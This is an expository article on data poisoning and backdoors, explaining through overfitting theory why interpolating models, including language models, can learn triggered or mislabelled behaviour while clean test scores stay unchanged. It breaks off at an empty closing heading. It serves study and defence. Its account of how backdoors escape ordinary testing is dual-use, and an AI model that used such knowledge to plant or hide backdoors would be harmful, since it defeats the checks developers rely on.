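# Why interpolating models can absorb poisoned training data without visible performance cost

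## Fitting every training point, poisoned data and what a test score shows

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker inserts or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model does something its developers did not intend. Developers of language models take much of their data from the public web, which adversaries can easily manipulate (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*). A poisoned model can fit every poisoned example exactly and misbehave as the attacker intended, while its score on an ordinary test stays the same.

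### Training error, test error and interpolation

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Training a model on it means adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels on the training images. The training error is the share of those images that the model gets wrong. The aim, though, is a low true risk, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines as the probability that the model misclassifies a randomly picked case. No one can compute that probability directly, so developers hold back some labelled examples and use the error on them, the test error, as an estimate. The estimate is good only if the test items come from the same source as the inputs the model will later receive, and an attacker has no reason to limit those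 inputs to that source.

An overparameterized model has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit its training set. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) show that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples, each described by d numbers. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images (32 by 32 pixels, three colours), this is about 103,000 parameters. One of the networks they trained on those images had 1.65 million parameters.

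A network may have enough parameters to fit any set of labels, but ordinary training may not find the right values for them. To test this, the researchers replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network with the same settings. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, about what random guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels, and with the usual measures against overfitting switched off, the network again reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test. A network can therefore reach a perfect training score whether or not it has learned anything that helps it classify new images.

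Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including mislabelled ones. Accidental labelling errors are called label noise. Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments in which they randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose with the share randomised. How much harm wrong labels do depends on the method. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) describes experiments with kernel machines, which predict using a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Some of these interpolated data with up to 80% of the labels randomised, and their error on similarly corrupted test data stayed very close to the lowest that any model could achieve.

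Theorists call overfitting benign when a model interpolates noisy data and its test error still approaches the best possible. They call it tempered when the noise raises test error by a limited amount that persists however much data is added. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is tempered. It interpolates by construction, and even with unlimited data its error can be up to twice the best possible.

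### Four kinds of poisoning

Label noise has no purpose behind it. Poison does, and the purpose largely decides whether a test will show the damage.

Some attackers poison training data to make a model worse at everything, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls availability poisoning. Early attacks made spam filters reject so much legitimate mail that the filters were of little use. An attacker may need to mislabel a large percentage of the training data to do this, and the damage usually shows in the standard performance figures.

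Targeted poisoning changes a model's answer on one or a few chosen inputs without altering the inputs themselves. For example, an attacker might want one particular file to pass a malware scanner. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) describes such attacks as harder to detect because they don't significantly reduce performance.

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give the example of a spam filter that works as its owner expects, except that it lets through messages carrying an inconspicuous mark. The attacker can put that mark on messages that did not exist when the model was trained, which makes a backdoor more useful than a change to one fixed input. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs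 on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

Poisoned data can also shift a model's general disposition. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) summarises recent work on fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In that work, fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples made language models behave badly on unrelated requests. The trait need not be harmful, or even visible in the data. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), models trained on data poisoned with obsolete bird names acquired a nineteenth-century persona. They adopted it mainly when the prompt contained a certain user name, so a shifted disposition can also be a backdoor.

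### Why an ordinary test misses a trigger

Clean error is the error on ordinary test data, into which nobody has put triggers. It is an average over ordinary inputs, and a simple bound follows from that. Write f for the model that clean training would have produced, f\* for the poisoned one, and q for the probability that an ordinary input happens to contain the trigger. Suppose the two models give the same answer whenever the trigger is absent. Then f\* can be wrong on an input only if f is wrong on it as well or the trigger is present, and so

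error(f\*) ≤ error(f) + q.

The worst case is the full q, which occurs only when f is right on every triggered input and f\* is wrong on every one.

If the trigger occurs in one ordinary input in a billion, a test of 10,000 items will contain an average of 10,000 × 0.000000001, or 0.00001, triggered items. The chance that it contains any is about 1 in 100,000, and a single triggered item would change the score by 0.01 percentage points. For a model with a true error of 10%, random variation in which items are chosen for the test already changes the score by about 0.3 percentage points (one standard deviation, √(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000)).

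A larger test set hardly helps. A developer would need about three billion items for a 95% chance of including at least one triggered item, and would then have to notice one odd mistake among some 300 million ordinary ones.

The attacker can add the trigger to inputs instead of waiting for it to appear by chance. The attack success rate is also an average, but only over triggered inputs, so it does not depend on q. It can be 100% while the clean error changes by at most one part in a billion.

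The same bound covers targeted poisoning, with q as the probability of meeting the chosen input. It is useless for availability poisoning, which affects nearly all inputs. If a test misses a shifted disposition that has no trigger, the reason is that its questions cover something else, not that the behaviour is rare. An arithmetic test, for example, would not reveal that a model has started to give reckless advice. The choice of questions matters a lot. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reports that bad behaviour carried over more strongly to prompts that shared the task of the fine-tuning data than to prompts that shared its subject area.

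### What the bound does not explain

The calculation depends entirely on the assumption that f\* and f agree wherever the trigger is absent. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, include a similar condition when they define a valid backdoored function as one that differs from the original on at most a share ε of random inputs but does differ on the trigger. This is reasonable in their setting, where the attacker can rewrite the model in any way. An attacker who can only add training examples lacks that control, so we still need to explain why training on poisoned data would produce a function that meets the condition.

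Fitting poisoned examples could make a model visibly worse on clean inputs. Training fits clean and poisoned examples with one shared set of parameters, so a change made to fit one example can alter answers elsewhere. A spam filter trained on some spam labeled "not spam" could come to treat the usual spam vocabulary as less suspicious and start letting unmarked spam through, which its owner would soon notice. Interpolation doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the model's answers only at the training points. Wrong labels do sometimes cause damage of this general kind, as when test error rose in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

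Backdoors often reduce a model's ordinary performance only slightly. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, found only a small drop in test accuracy in backdoored image classifiers, and Souly and colleagues found the ordinary capabilities of their fine-tuned language models largely unaffected. Training error doesn't reveal the poisoning either, because an interpolating model fits every training example, including the poisoned ones. A model too small to fit everything might leave the poisoned examples among its training mistakes, where someone could inspect them.

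Classical learning theory does little to explain this. Its guarantees rely on the true risk being close to the training error, but a model that interpolates noisy data has zero training error and a true risk no lower than the noise level. Belkin proposes instead that successful methods pick the smoothest function, in some suitable sense, among all those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of a single fitted model with good performance on new cases. Their objection seems right about the general principle, but it doesn't apply to the narrower proofs for particular methods, some of which Belkin reviews. The idea of spikes comes from this narrower work.

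### Three accounts of why the damage stays contained

In the spike account, the model keeps the rule that fits the clean data and adds a spike, a sharp correction around each bad training point that is too narrow to affect ordinary inputs. In the unused-directions account, the trigger changes features that never vary in clean data, so the model can learn a second rule for those features without changing its answers on clean inputs. In the easy-feature account, the trigger is a simple pattern that predicts the attacker's label very reliably, and the model learns it early in training, as it would any useful natural feature.

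The spike account has solid mathematics behind it, but only for labels that are wrong at random, so applying it to backdoors is an extrapolation. Mirzaei and colleagues say only that a backdoor is "somewhat similar" to benign overfitting. Manoj and Blum developed the unused-directions account for backdoors. The easy-feature account also comes from backdoor research. NIST cites work by Khaddaj and colleagues showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature of the data.

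All three are compatible with an unchanged test score, so the test score cannot decide between them. They come apart on four other points.

A spike covers only the immediate surroundings of one training example. Taken literally, it would not affect a new input that carries the trigger but otherwise resembles none of the poisoned examples. A second rule or a learned feature would apply wherever the trigger appears. In a small experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 and 500 poisoned images of the same digits, which had a trigger and the wrong label 7. The network also classified 60.5% of triggered images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although those digits were never poisoned. Without the trigger, it classified at most 0.3% as 7. Narrow spikes around the poisoned images do not produce that by themselves. The spike account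 can explain it only by adding that triggered images lie close together in whatever internal representation the network uses.

A model should learn spikes late in training, because each bad point contradicts the general pattern and needs its own correction. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that training takes longer to converge as the share of random labels rises. The model should learn an easy feature early, perhaps before it has mastered the real task. Manoj and Blum analyse only the finished classifier, so their results don't establish the order of learning.

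A poisoning attack's success may depend on the number of poisoned examples (the poison count) or their share of the training data (the poison rate). In Manoj and Blum's theorem, the number of poisoned examples that suffices depends on the capacity of the model class and the attacker's desired success rate, but not on the size of the clean set, so the poison rate can shrink towards zero as the clean set grows. Souly and colleagues found that the count mattered far more than the rate in language models. Spikes also suggest that the count matters, since extra clean data elsewhere does not remove the spike at a poisoned point, though nearby clean examples could confine it. If the trigger is an easy feature, its effect should depend on how well it predicts the label compared with everything else in the input, and clean data can even help the attacker. In the digit experiment, the network trained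 on the same 500 poisoned images without the 9,000 clean ones answered 7 on only 9.8% of the triggered images of unpoisoned digits.

If the poison sits in spikes, anything that keeps a model from fitting isolated points exactly should weaken it. If it sits in unused directions, finding and removing the capacity that clean data doesn't use should work better. NIST reports that Khaddaj and colleagues assume the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, then look for the training examples that support it and delete them. The expected effect differs most for early stopping, the common practice of ending training before the model has fitted every example. Early stopping should prevent spikes from forming, but if the backdoor is an easy feature, the model would learn it before training stopped. A developer who relied on early stopping could then end up with a model that had learned the backdoor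 thoroughly and the ordinary task a little less well.

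## How an interpolating model fits a wrong label with a local spike

A model with spikes is the sum of two functions. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, a survey of the theory, write it as

f̂(x) = f̂₀(x) + Δ(x),

where f̂₀ is a smooth part that predicts and Δ is a spiky part that fits whatever f̂₀ gets wrong in training. The clean error hardly changes as long as Δ is close to zero on nearly all inputs.

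Some standard methods produce this sum without anyone adding the spikes by hand. An old example is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which predicts a weighted average of the labels of all training points within some distance h. If a training point's weight grows without limit as the input approaches it, that weight dominates the average at the point itself, and the estimator reproduces the point's label exactly. A little further away, the neighbours' labels largely determine the prediction again. The shape of the weights near zero distance determines whether the method interpolates, and h determines how much it smooths. With a suitable weight function and h, the method learns smooth functions as fast as any method can, even though it fits every noisy label.

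### The minimum-norm interpolator

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of an input's features. With n training examples and more than n features, infinitely many sets of weights usually fit the data exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the one whose weight vector θ is shortest. If the rows of the matrix X are the training inputs and y is the list of labels, it is

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

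Gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train most models, reaches this solution if the weights start at zero. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights always remain a combination of those inputs.

The prediction at a new input x is a weighted sum of the training labels:

f̂(x) = Σ yᵢ ωᵢ(x), where ωᵢ(x) is the i-th entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹Xx.

The function ωᵢ equals 1 at training point i and 0 at every other training point. Flipping label i from +1 to −1 changes the prediction by −2ωᵢ(x) at every x. The harm from a wrong label depends on how large ωᵢ is at inputs outside the training set.

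To see when it is small, sort the features by variance, and call the first k strong and the rest weak. (If the features are correlated, sort the uncorrelated combinations of them.) The matrix XXᵀ, which records how much each pair of training inputs overlaps, is then the sum of a strong part and a weak part. Suppose there are very many weak features and they are nearly independent. Each diagonal entry of the weak part adds up thousands of squares, so it comes out close to the same number, γ, for every example. Each off-diagonal entry adds up thousands of products with random signs, which mostly cancel. The weak part is therefore close to γ times the identity matrix, and the weights on the strong features become

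θ̂(strong) ≈ Xₛᵀ(XₛXₛᵀ + γI)⁻¹y,

with Xₛ for the strong columns of X. This is the formula for ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights and does not interpolate. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin call the effect self-induced regularization, because nobody put a penalty in. The weak features absorb whatever the ridge-like part leaves unfitted. Each training example has its own nearly private direction among them, and the weights along that direction make up the difference between the smooth prediction and the label.

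### Five wrong labels among a hundred

An example training set has 100 points, each labeled +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, equal to the true label, and 10,000 independent weak features with mean zero and variance 1/10,000, so the weak part has a length of about 1. Five of the points have flipped labels.

Flipping five labels lowers the weight on the strong feature from 100/101, or 0.99, to (95 − 5)/101, or 0.89. The table shows how the two parts add up for inputs whose true label is +1.

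| Input | Strong feature | Weak features | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training point, correct label | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Training point, flipped label | 0.89 | −1.89 | −1 |
| New input | 0.89 | about ±0.04 | about 0.89 |

Each flip moves the prediction at its own point by 2, from +1 to −1. At a new input, the flip's effect through the weak features is 2 times the overlap between the random weak parts of the two inputs. That overlap is typically about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so the effect is about 0.02 in either direction. Five such effects with random signs add up to about √5 × 0.02, or 0.045.

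The flips also lower the weight on the strong feature, by 0.02 each and 0.10 in total. A regression on the strong feature alone, which cannot fit the wrong labels, would also give a weight of 0.90, so interpolation does not cause this drop. The spikes add only the scatter of about 0.04, which would have to be roughly twenty times larger to turn a new input's prediction negative. The model therefore fits all five wrong labels and makes practically no mistakes on ordinary inputs.

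With 200 weak features instead of 10,000, and the same total variance, the private directions overlap much more. The scatter at a new input rises to about 0.44, and the model gets roughly one new input in fifty wrong.

The word "spike" is a little misleading here, because the correction is linear along one direction in a 10,000-dimensional space. It looks local only because a random input has almost no component in that direction. The correction does change the model's answer for inputs with a sizable component in that direction, which matters when someone chooses inputs deliberately.

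### How many weak directions are enough

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this mechanism succeeds. Write λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … for the variances of the data in its different directions. Two "effective ranks" measure how many weak directions remain after the first k:

rₖ = (Σ λᵢ) / λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ², with all sums over i > k.

Both ranks equal p if the p remaining directions have equal variance, and both are close to 1 if one direction has far more variance than the rest combined.

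Now let k be the smallest number for which rₖ is at least bn, where b is a fixed constant. This is the point where the leftover directions are numerous and even enough to act as a ridge penalty. If k is well below n, the expected error that label noise adds is, up to constant factors,

σ² (k/n + n/Rₖ),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The term k/n is the ordinary price of estimating k weights from n examples. The term n/Rₖ is the part of the spikes that leaks into predictions at new inputs. If no k below a certain fraction of n qualifies, the added error is at least a constant fraction of σ², however large n is.

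Overfitting is benign when r₀/n, k/n and n/Rₖ all go to zero as the data grow. The condition on r₀ keeps the total variance small enough that the built-in penalty doesn't distort the signal. In the example, r₀ is 2, k is 1 and R₁ is 10,000, so the ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01.

These conditions are hard to meet. For a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, variances that fall like 1/i^α don't meet them for any α above 1. In that case rₖ is about k/(α − 1), so the k that satisfies the definition grows in proportion to n, and k/n never shrinks. Variances proportional to 1/(i ln^β(i + 1)) meet the conditions when β is above 1, but this is a very narrow class. Benign overfitting is much easier to get when the number of dimensions is finite and grows faster than the number of examples.

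The choice of norm and the distribution of the data also matter. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) recovers the same criteria for the Euclidean norm, but finds that Gaussian and non-Gaussian data can behave very differently under the ℓ1 norm, which sums absolute values. Bartlett, Long and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't apply directly to deep networks, even very wide ones that are nearly linear in their parameters, because the features of such a network are not built from independent components.

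### When the dimension stays fixed

A fixed input dimension is the more realistic case, because developers collect more data for the same kind of input. An image model's inputs, for example, don't gain pixels as its training set grows. The results for a fixed dimension are mostly negative.

In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) studied similarity-based kernel methods and considered any function that meets two conditions. First, its training error is below the noise level σ² by some fixed fraction, so it has fitted at least part of the noise. Second, its norm, which measures the size of its derivatives, is at most a constant multiple of the minimum-norm interpolator's. They proved for a range of common kernels that, with high probability, every such function has an excess error of at least a constant times σ² for all large n, so more data does not push the error below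 that bound.

A function with moderate derivatives cannot jump to a wrong label and straight back, so it is noticeably off in a region around each noisy point. Each region takes up around 1/n of the input space, and the number of noisy points is proportional to n, so together the regions cover a fixed share of the space. Only narrower spikes would avoid this, and they need larger derivatives.

This counts against a simple reading of Belkin's proposal that successful methods pick the smoothest function that fits the data. In low dimension, with noisy labels, the smoothest interpolator spreads each error too widely. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) extended the negative result to many more measures of smoothness and to functions that only approximately minimise the norm. Its lower bound on the excess error gets weaker for rougher functions,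 as one would expect if an interpolator needs roughness.

Haas and colleagues also showed how to supply it. Their "spiky-smooth" kernel adds a small, very narrow similarity function to an ordinary one:

k(x, x′) = k_smooth(x, x′) + ρ · k_spike(x, x′).

The spike term is 1 when x and x′ are equal and falls to nearly zero a tiny distance away. It is nearly zero between different training points, so it adds ρ times the identity to the kernel matrix. The algebra is then the same as for the weak features, so the smooth kernel performs ridge regression with penalty ρ and the narrow kernel fits the residuals.

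Haas and colleagues proved that this method's error approaches the best possible in any fixed dimension d, provided ρ shrinks slowly and the width of the spikes shrinks slightly faster than n^(−2/d). The closest pair among n random points in d dimensions is typically about n^(−2/d) apart, so the spikes have to be narrower than the smallest gap in the data. With the right settings, the method learns at the optimal rate up to a logarithmic factor, so interpolation barely slows learning.

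Standard networks have no such ingredient. Most use ReLU, an activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit) that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. A very wide network trained by gradient descent behaves like a kernel method with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. Haas and colleagues proved that fully connected ReLU networks in this limit do not overfit benignly in fixed dimension.

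They then repaired the networks by adding a small, high-frequency sine wave, with an amplitude of about 0.014, to the ReLU activation. In a test with 15 noisy points on a circle and 20,000 hidden units, the ordinary ReLU network interpolated the data and generalised poorly. The network with the added sine wave also interpolated the data, with sharp spikes, but came close to the lowest possible error. Removing the sine wave after training left only the smooth part. The test demonstrates the mechanism neatly, but on a toy problem, and they did not know how to extend the design to more complex networks and data.

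### Trained networks mostly pay a price

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) introduced tempered overfitting, a category between benign and catastrophic overfitting. The paper classifies methods by their expected test error as the number of training samples, n, goes to infinity. Overfitting is catastrophic if that error grows without bound or, in classification, converges to the error of random guessing.

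In kernel regression without a penalty, the kernel's eigenvalues play the role of the variances λᵢ above, and the regime depends on how fast they fall. If they fall like 1/i^α, with α above 1, the limiting test error is ασ², of which σ² is unavoidable. For ReLU tangent kernels on d-dimensional data, α is (d + 1)/d, so the excess error is σ²/d, which is 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions and 0.1% in a thousand. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall much faster, so its overfitting is catastrophic. The exact values rest on approximations from statistical physics, but Haas and colleagues proved that ReLU kernels are not benign.

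The same researchers trained real networks on data with deliberately flipped labels. One was a large image classifier trained to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. When it was trained to interpolation, its error on clean test images rose with the share of flipped labels, and the errors persisted as the training set grew. Even a small network trained to output a constant 1 never fully learned to do so. In classification, the clean test error seemed to approach a line with a slope of one against the share of flipped labels, so flipping 10% of the labels added roughly 10 percentage points to the error rate.

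The nearest-neighbour rule has exactly this slope when the classes are cleanly separated, since with 10% wrong labels it gives a new input a wrong label 10% of the time. The networks therefore behave as though their spikes were about as wide as the gaps between training points, whereas benign overfitting requires much narrower ones. Still, an increase in test error proportional to the share of wrong labels is hard to notice when that share is very small, so tempered overfitting could hide a handful of wrong labels nearly as well as benign overfitting.

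Classifiers of house-number digits approached zero clean error when training was stopped early at the best moment, even with a sizeable share of flipped labels. In a regression test, a network came close to the best possible error early in training, then got worse as it began to fit the noise. Early stopping may help because an overparameterized network has to move its weights far from their random starting values to fit noisy labels, a finding by Li and colleagues that *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites.

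So the best evidence places interpolating networks in the tempered regime and early-stopped ones close to the benign regime. This evidence comes from moderately sized data sets, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether interpolating networks fall in a different regime on some tasks. The regime could also depend on input dimension. Karhadkar and colleagues describe a result by Kornowski and others that two-layer networks overfit benignly when the input dimension exceeds about n² log n, where n is the number of training examples, but only in a tempered way in one dimension. Practical data sets fall far short of that threshold. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so n² alone is 2.5 billion, while each image has only 3,072 numbers. The condition is sufficient for benign overfitting but may not be necessary.

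### Newer results on networks and transformers

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, asked how much of this depends on the training method. They considered drawing a network at random from all ReLU networks of a given size that fit the data. If some small network computes the true function, a huge number of large networks contain a near-copy of it, with most of their other weights free to take any value. A randomly drawn network is therefore likely to generalise.

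Wrong labels complicate the argument because the small network no longer fits the data. To fit them, Madhow and Wang add units that produce a narrow bump at each corrupted point. If m of the n labels are wrong and m/n goes to zero, the random network's error also goes to zero, even if an adversary picks the labels. If a constant share ε is wrong, the error is guaranteed to be at most about W × ε, where W is the network's width, ignoring logarithmic and some other factors. This resembles tempered overfitting, but the guarantee is weak. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound is uninformative for a network 1,000 units wide unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

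The bumps are also only a proof device, and Madhow and Wang do not expect the random network to contain them. Nobody could carry out the random draw in practice. But the theorem does establish that a network can interpolate a few wrong labels without much damage, even if the training method has no special property that makes this possible.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, show a similar range of behaviour. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) analyses a two-layer transformer trained on partly flipped labels. Depending on the inputs' signal-to-noise ratio, training either learns the signal and converges or learns the noise and diverges. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) studies models that learn from labelled examples in their input without changing their parameters. When only those examples had noisy labels,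 the models reproduced the wrong labels but still predicted well in nearly every configuration. When the test questions had noisy labels too, a higher dimension could make the models collapse unless the signal grew with it.

Two studies examined how trained networks store wrong answers internally. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 5% of the 40,000 training sums. By the end, the models gave the right answer to almost all new sums and correctly labeled training sums, and they reproduced almost all of the wrong answers they had been trained on. Their outputs therefore follow the rule of addition, with local spikes at the mislabeled sums.

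The sum f̂₀ + Δ can describe what a network computes without corresponding to two separable sets of units. On the examples with wrong sums, an intermediate layer still represented the correct first digit about half of the time, and the last layer replaced it with the memorised one. In a second task, with questions about chains of relationships, the model had to identify an intermediate person to work out the correct answer. Removing the information about that person also damaged the model's recall of memorised wrong answers, which in principle didn't need it. Du and colleagues conclude that memorisation builds on the general computation and is spread over many parts of the input, unlike a separate look-up table.

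Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, came closer to separating the rule from the memorised noise. They trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, where the correct rule has a known form made of waves. When they kept only the strongest frequency in each unit's weights, the resulting network followed the rule, and the frequencies they removed mostly contained the memorised noise. Even with 80% wrong labels, the filtered network was nearly perfect on new sums, although noise had badly corrupted the full network's answers. Sorting whole units into "rule" and "noise" groups worked less well, because most units contributed to both.

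The two studies differ on when networks fit wrong labels. In the addition experiment, the model at first gave correct answers even for the examples with wrong labels, reaching nearly 100% by step 4,000. It began to memorise the wrong labels only after step 5,000, as one would expect if spikes form late. Liu and Lu found that their networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones at the start of training, with several training methods and also on images of handwritten digits. Their explanation is that when every training step uses the whole data set, an example with a wrong label can influence training more than one with a correct label. Whether networks learn the general pattern before the exceptions therefore depends on how they are trained, so late learning is a less reliable sign of a spike.

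## When an attacker chooses the wrong labels

Random label errors partly cancel out. In the example with five flipped labels, their combined effect on a new prediction was only about 0.045. An attacker can look for errors that all shift the prediction in the same direction, which would bring the total to 0.10. Results about random noise therefore don't automatically apply to poisoned data.

### Regression with worst-case errors

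Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer (2020), in *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers*, put no conditions on the label errors at all. An attacker may pick them after seeing every training input and the true rule. Write ξᵢ for the error in label i, θ\* for the true weights and λᵢ for the variances of the data in different directions, as before. If the inputs are Gaussian and the weak directions are numerous enough, the minimum-norm interpolator's expected squared error at a new input is, up to a constant factor, at most

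(1/n) Σ ξᵢ² + ‖θ\*‖² · (1/n) Σ λᵢ,

where the second sum leaves out the strongest directions, up to a fixed fraction of n. That second term is there even when all the labels are right. The attacker controls only the first term, the average squared label error.

Flipping a label from +1 to −1 is an error of size 2, so m flipped labels among n contribute 4m/n to the mean squared label error. For 250 flips in a million examples, this is 0.001. A prediction has to be off by at least 1 to land in the wrong class, so the flips can change the class of at most about 0.1% of ordinary inputs, times the unspecified constant. The worst case is proportional to the poison rate, so a small amount of poison stays hard to see in a test score.

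Even where random noise would be benign, an attacker who chooses errors of the same average size σ² can keep the prediction error at a constant multiple of σ² however much data there is. Chinot and colleagues prove that no method, interpolating or not, can avoid this. In their proof, the attacker picks errors that make the data look exactly like the output of a second rule, so no method can tell which rule is the true one. Methods that penalise large weights therefore lose their usual advantage over interpolation. With random noise and only s relevant features out of p, such a method can reach an error of about σ² s log(p/s)/n, while the matching interpolator stays at about σ².

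The attack in that proof changes every label slightly, whereas poison usually changes a few labels completely, so a real attacker may do less damage than the bound allows. For some data, the choice of errors hardly matters. *On the robustness of the minimum ℓ₂ interpolator* (Chinot and Lerasle, 2020) shows that when the noise is large compared with the signal, and the variances fall in a suitable way, an error vector of any shape does about as much damage as the worst one.

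### A network that memorises a mislabelled region

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, extend the question to two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent. Their data form two clusters, centred at μ and −μ. The attacker decides how likely the label of each possible input is to flip, as long as the average flip rate is at most η. They prove that the network fits every training label and that its test error, on labels with the same flips, is at most

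η + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp)),

where p is the input dimension and C is a constant. Even a perfect classifier can make errors at the rate η here, because the test labels contain flips too.

Under the theorem, a backdoor attacker may spend the whole budget on one kind of input and mislabel every training example of that kind. The network reproduces all of those labels, but the proof shows that it also classifies nearly all new inputs from the clean distribution correctly, with a margin. If the exponential term is much smaller than η, that includes most new inputs of the mislabelled kind, so the network has memorised the attacker's examples without learning what they have in common.

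This happens because the theorem requires p to be larger than a multiple of n² log n, which puts all training inputs nearly at right angles to one another. Frei and colleagues also show that the loss on every example falls at roughly the same rate, which keeps the mislabelled ones from dominating the training. Image collections such as CIFAR-10 are far from meeting the requirement on p. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can't insert inputs from outside the clean distribution, but adding a trigger usually creates such inputs.

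### Small in volume but close to everything

So far, the wrong labels do little harm to ordinary predictions. The harm shows up in the adversarial risk, the probability that some small change to a test input makes the model err:

P(some z within distance r of x has f(z) ≠ the true label of x).

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) pointed out in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* that a model can have almost no clean error and still make a mistake close to every input. Each mislabelled training point has a small "basin of attraction" in which the model gives the wrong answer. If a method's error approaches the best possible as the training set grows, the total probability of these basins goes to zero. But if every part of the input space has some label noise, the basins also become dense, so any region, however small, eventually contains part of one.

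The proof starts by covering the input space with finitely many balls of radius ε. Each training point has some chance of landing in a given ball with a wrong label, so with enough data every ball contains a mislabelled point. An interpolating model errs at that point, and every other input in the ball is at most 2ε away from it. The argument works for any ε, but a smaller ε requires more data.

In high dimensions, a region can have very little volume and still extend far. Belkin and colleagues analyse a method that divides the space into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) with training points at the corners, and interpolates linearly inside each. If one corner has a wrong label, the model errs on 1/2^d of the simplex, or about 0.1% in ten dimensions. Yet this region extends halfway along every edge from the bad corner. A random test input will almost never fall into it, but an attacker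 who knows the direction can easily move an input there.

### How many wrong labels are enough

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this into a statement about finite data. Suppose that K balls of radius ρ together contain at least a share c₁ of all inputs, that each ball contains at least c₂/K, and that all inputs in a ball belong to one class. Draw m training examples and flip each label with probability η. If

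m ≥ (K / (η c₂)) · ln(K/δ),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least c₁ for changes of size 2ρ.

Take 10 balls that don't overlap, each with 9% of the inputs, so that c₁ and c₂ are both 0.9. With 1% label noise and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires

10 / (0.01 × 0.9) × ln(200) ≈ 5,900 examples.

A given training example has a 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009 probability of landing in a particular ball with a wrong label. With 5,900 examples, the chance that a particular ball contains no wrong label is about 0.5%, so the chance that at least one of the ten balls contains none is at most 5%. So with at least 95% probability, about 59 wrong labels (1% of 5,900) put 90% of ordinary inputs within 2ρ of a mistake.

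Making the spikes narrower does not weaken this lower bound on adversarial risk, although Haas and colleagues showed that it solves the problem of clean error in fixed dimension. Sanyal and colleagues describe a classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled training points. Its clean error is zero, and the theorem still applies to it.

An attacker can place one wrong label at the centre of each ball, and so needs only 10 wrong labels, compared with 59 when the errors are random. Every input in a ball is then within ρ of a mistake instead of 2ρ. The number of clean examples doesn't matter, provided the model still fits the 10 wrong labels.

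Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, prove that the attacker's advantage is never much larger than this. They compare a poisoner, who inserts mislabelled points anywhere in the data's range, with uniform noise at the same rate. Uniform noise guarantees at least half the adversarial risk that the poisoner can guarantee, provided the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor and the adversarial perturbations are twice as large. The logarithm comes from the coupon collector's problem, in which collecting all N kinds of coupon takes about N log N random draws, but only N if the collector can choose each one.

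The effect of wrong labels also depends on which examples have them. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled about 9% of the images. These networks were almost as robust as those trained on the original labels, while uniform label noise at the same rate reduced robustness more. The human errors were mostly on unusual images, which have few similar inputs that a wrong label could make vulnerable. An attacker who wants to make many inputs vulnerable would therefore prefer to mislabel typical examples, while one targeting a single odd input has less reason to worry about affecting others.

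### Theory and experiment in high dimension

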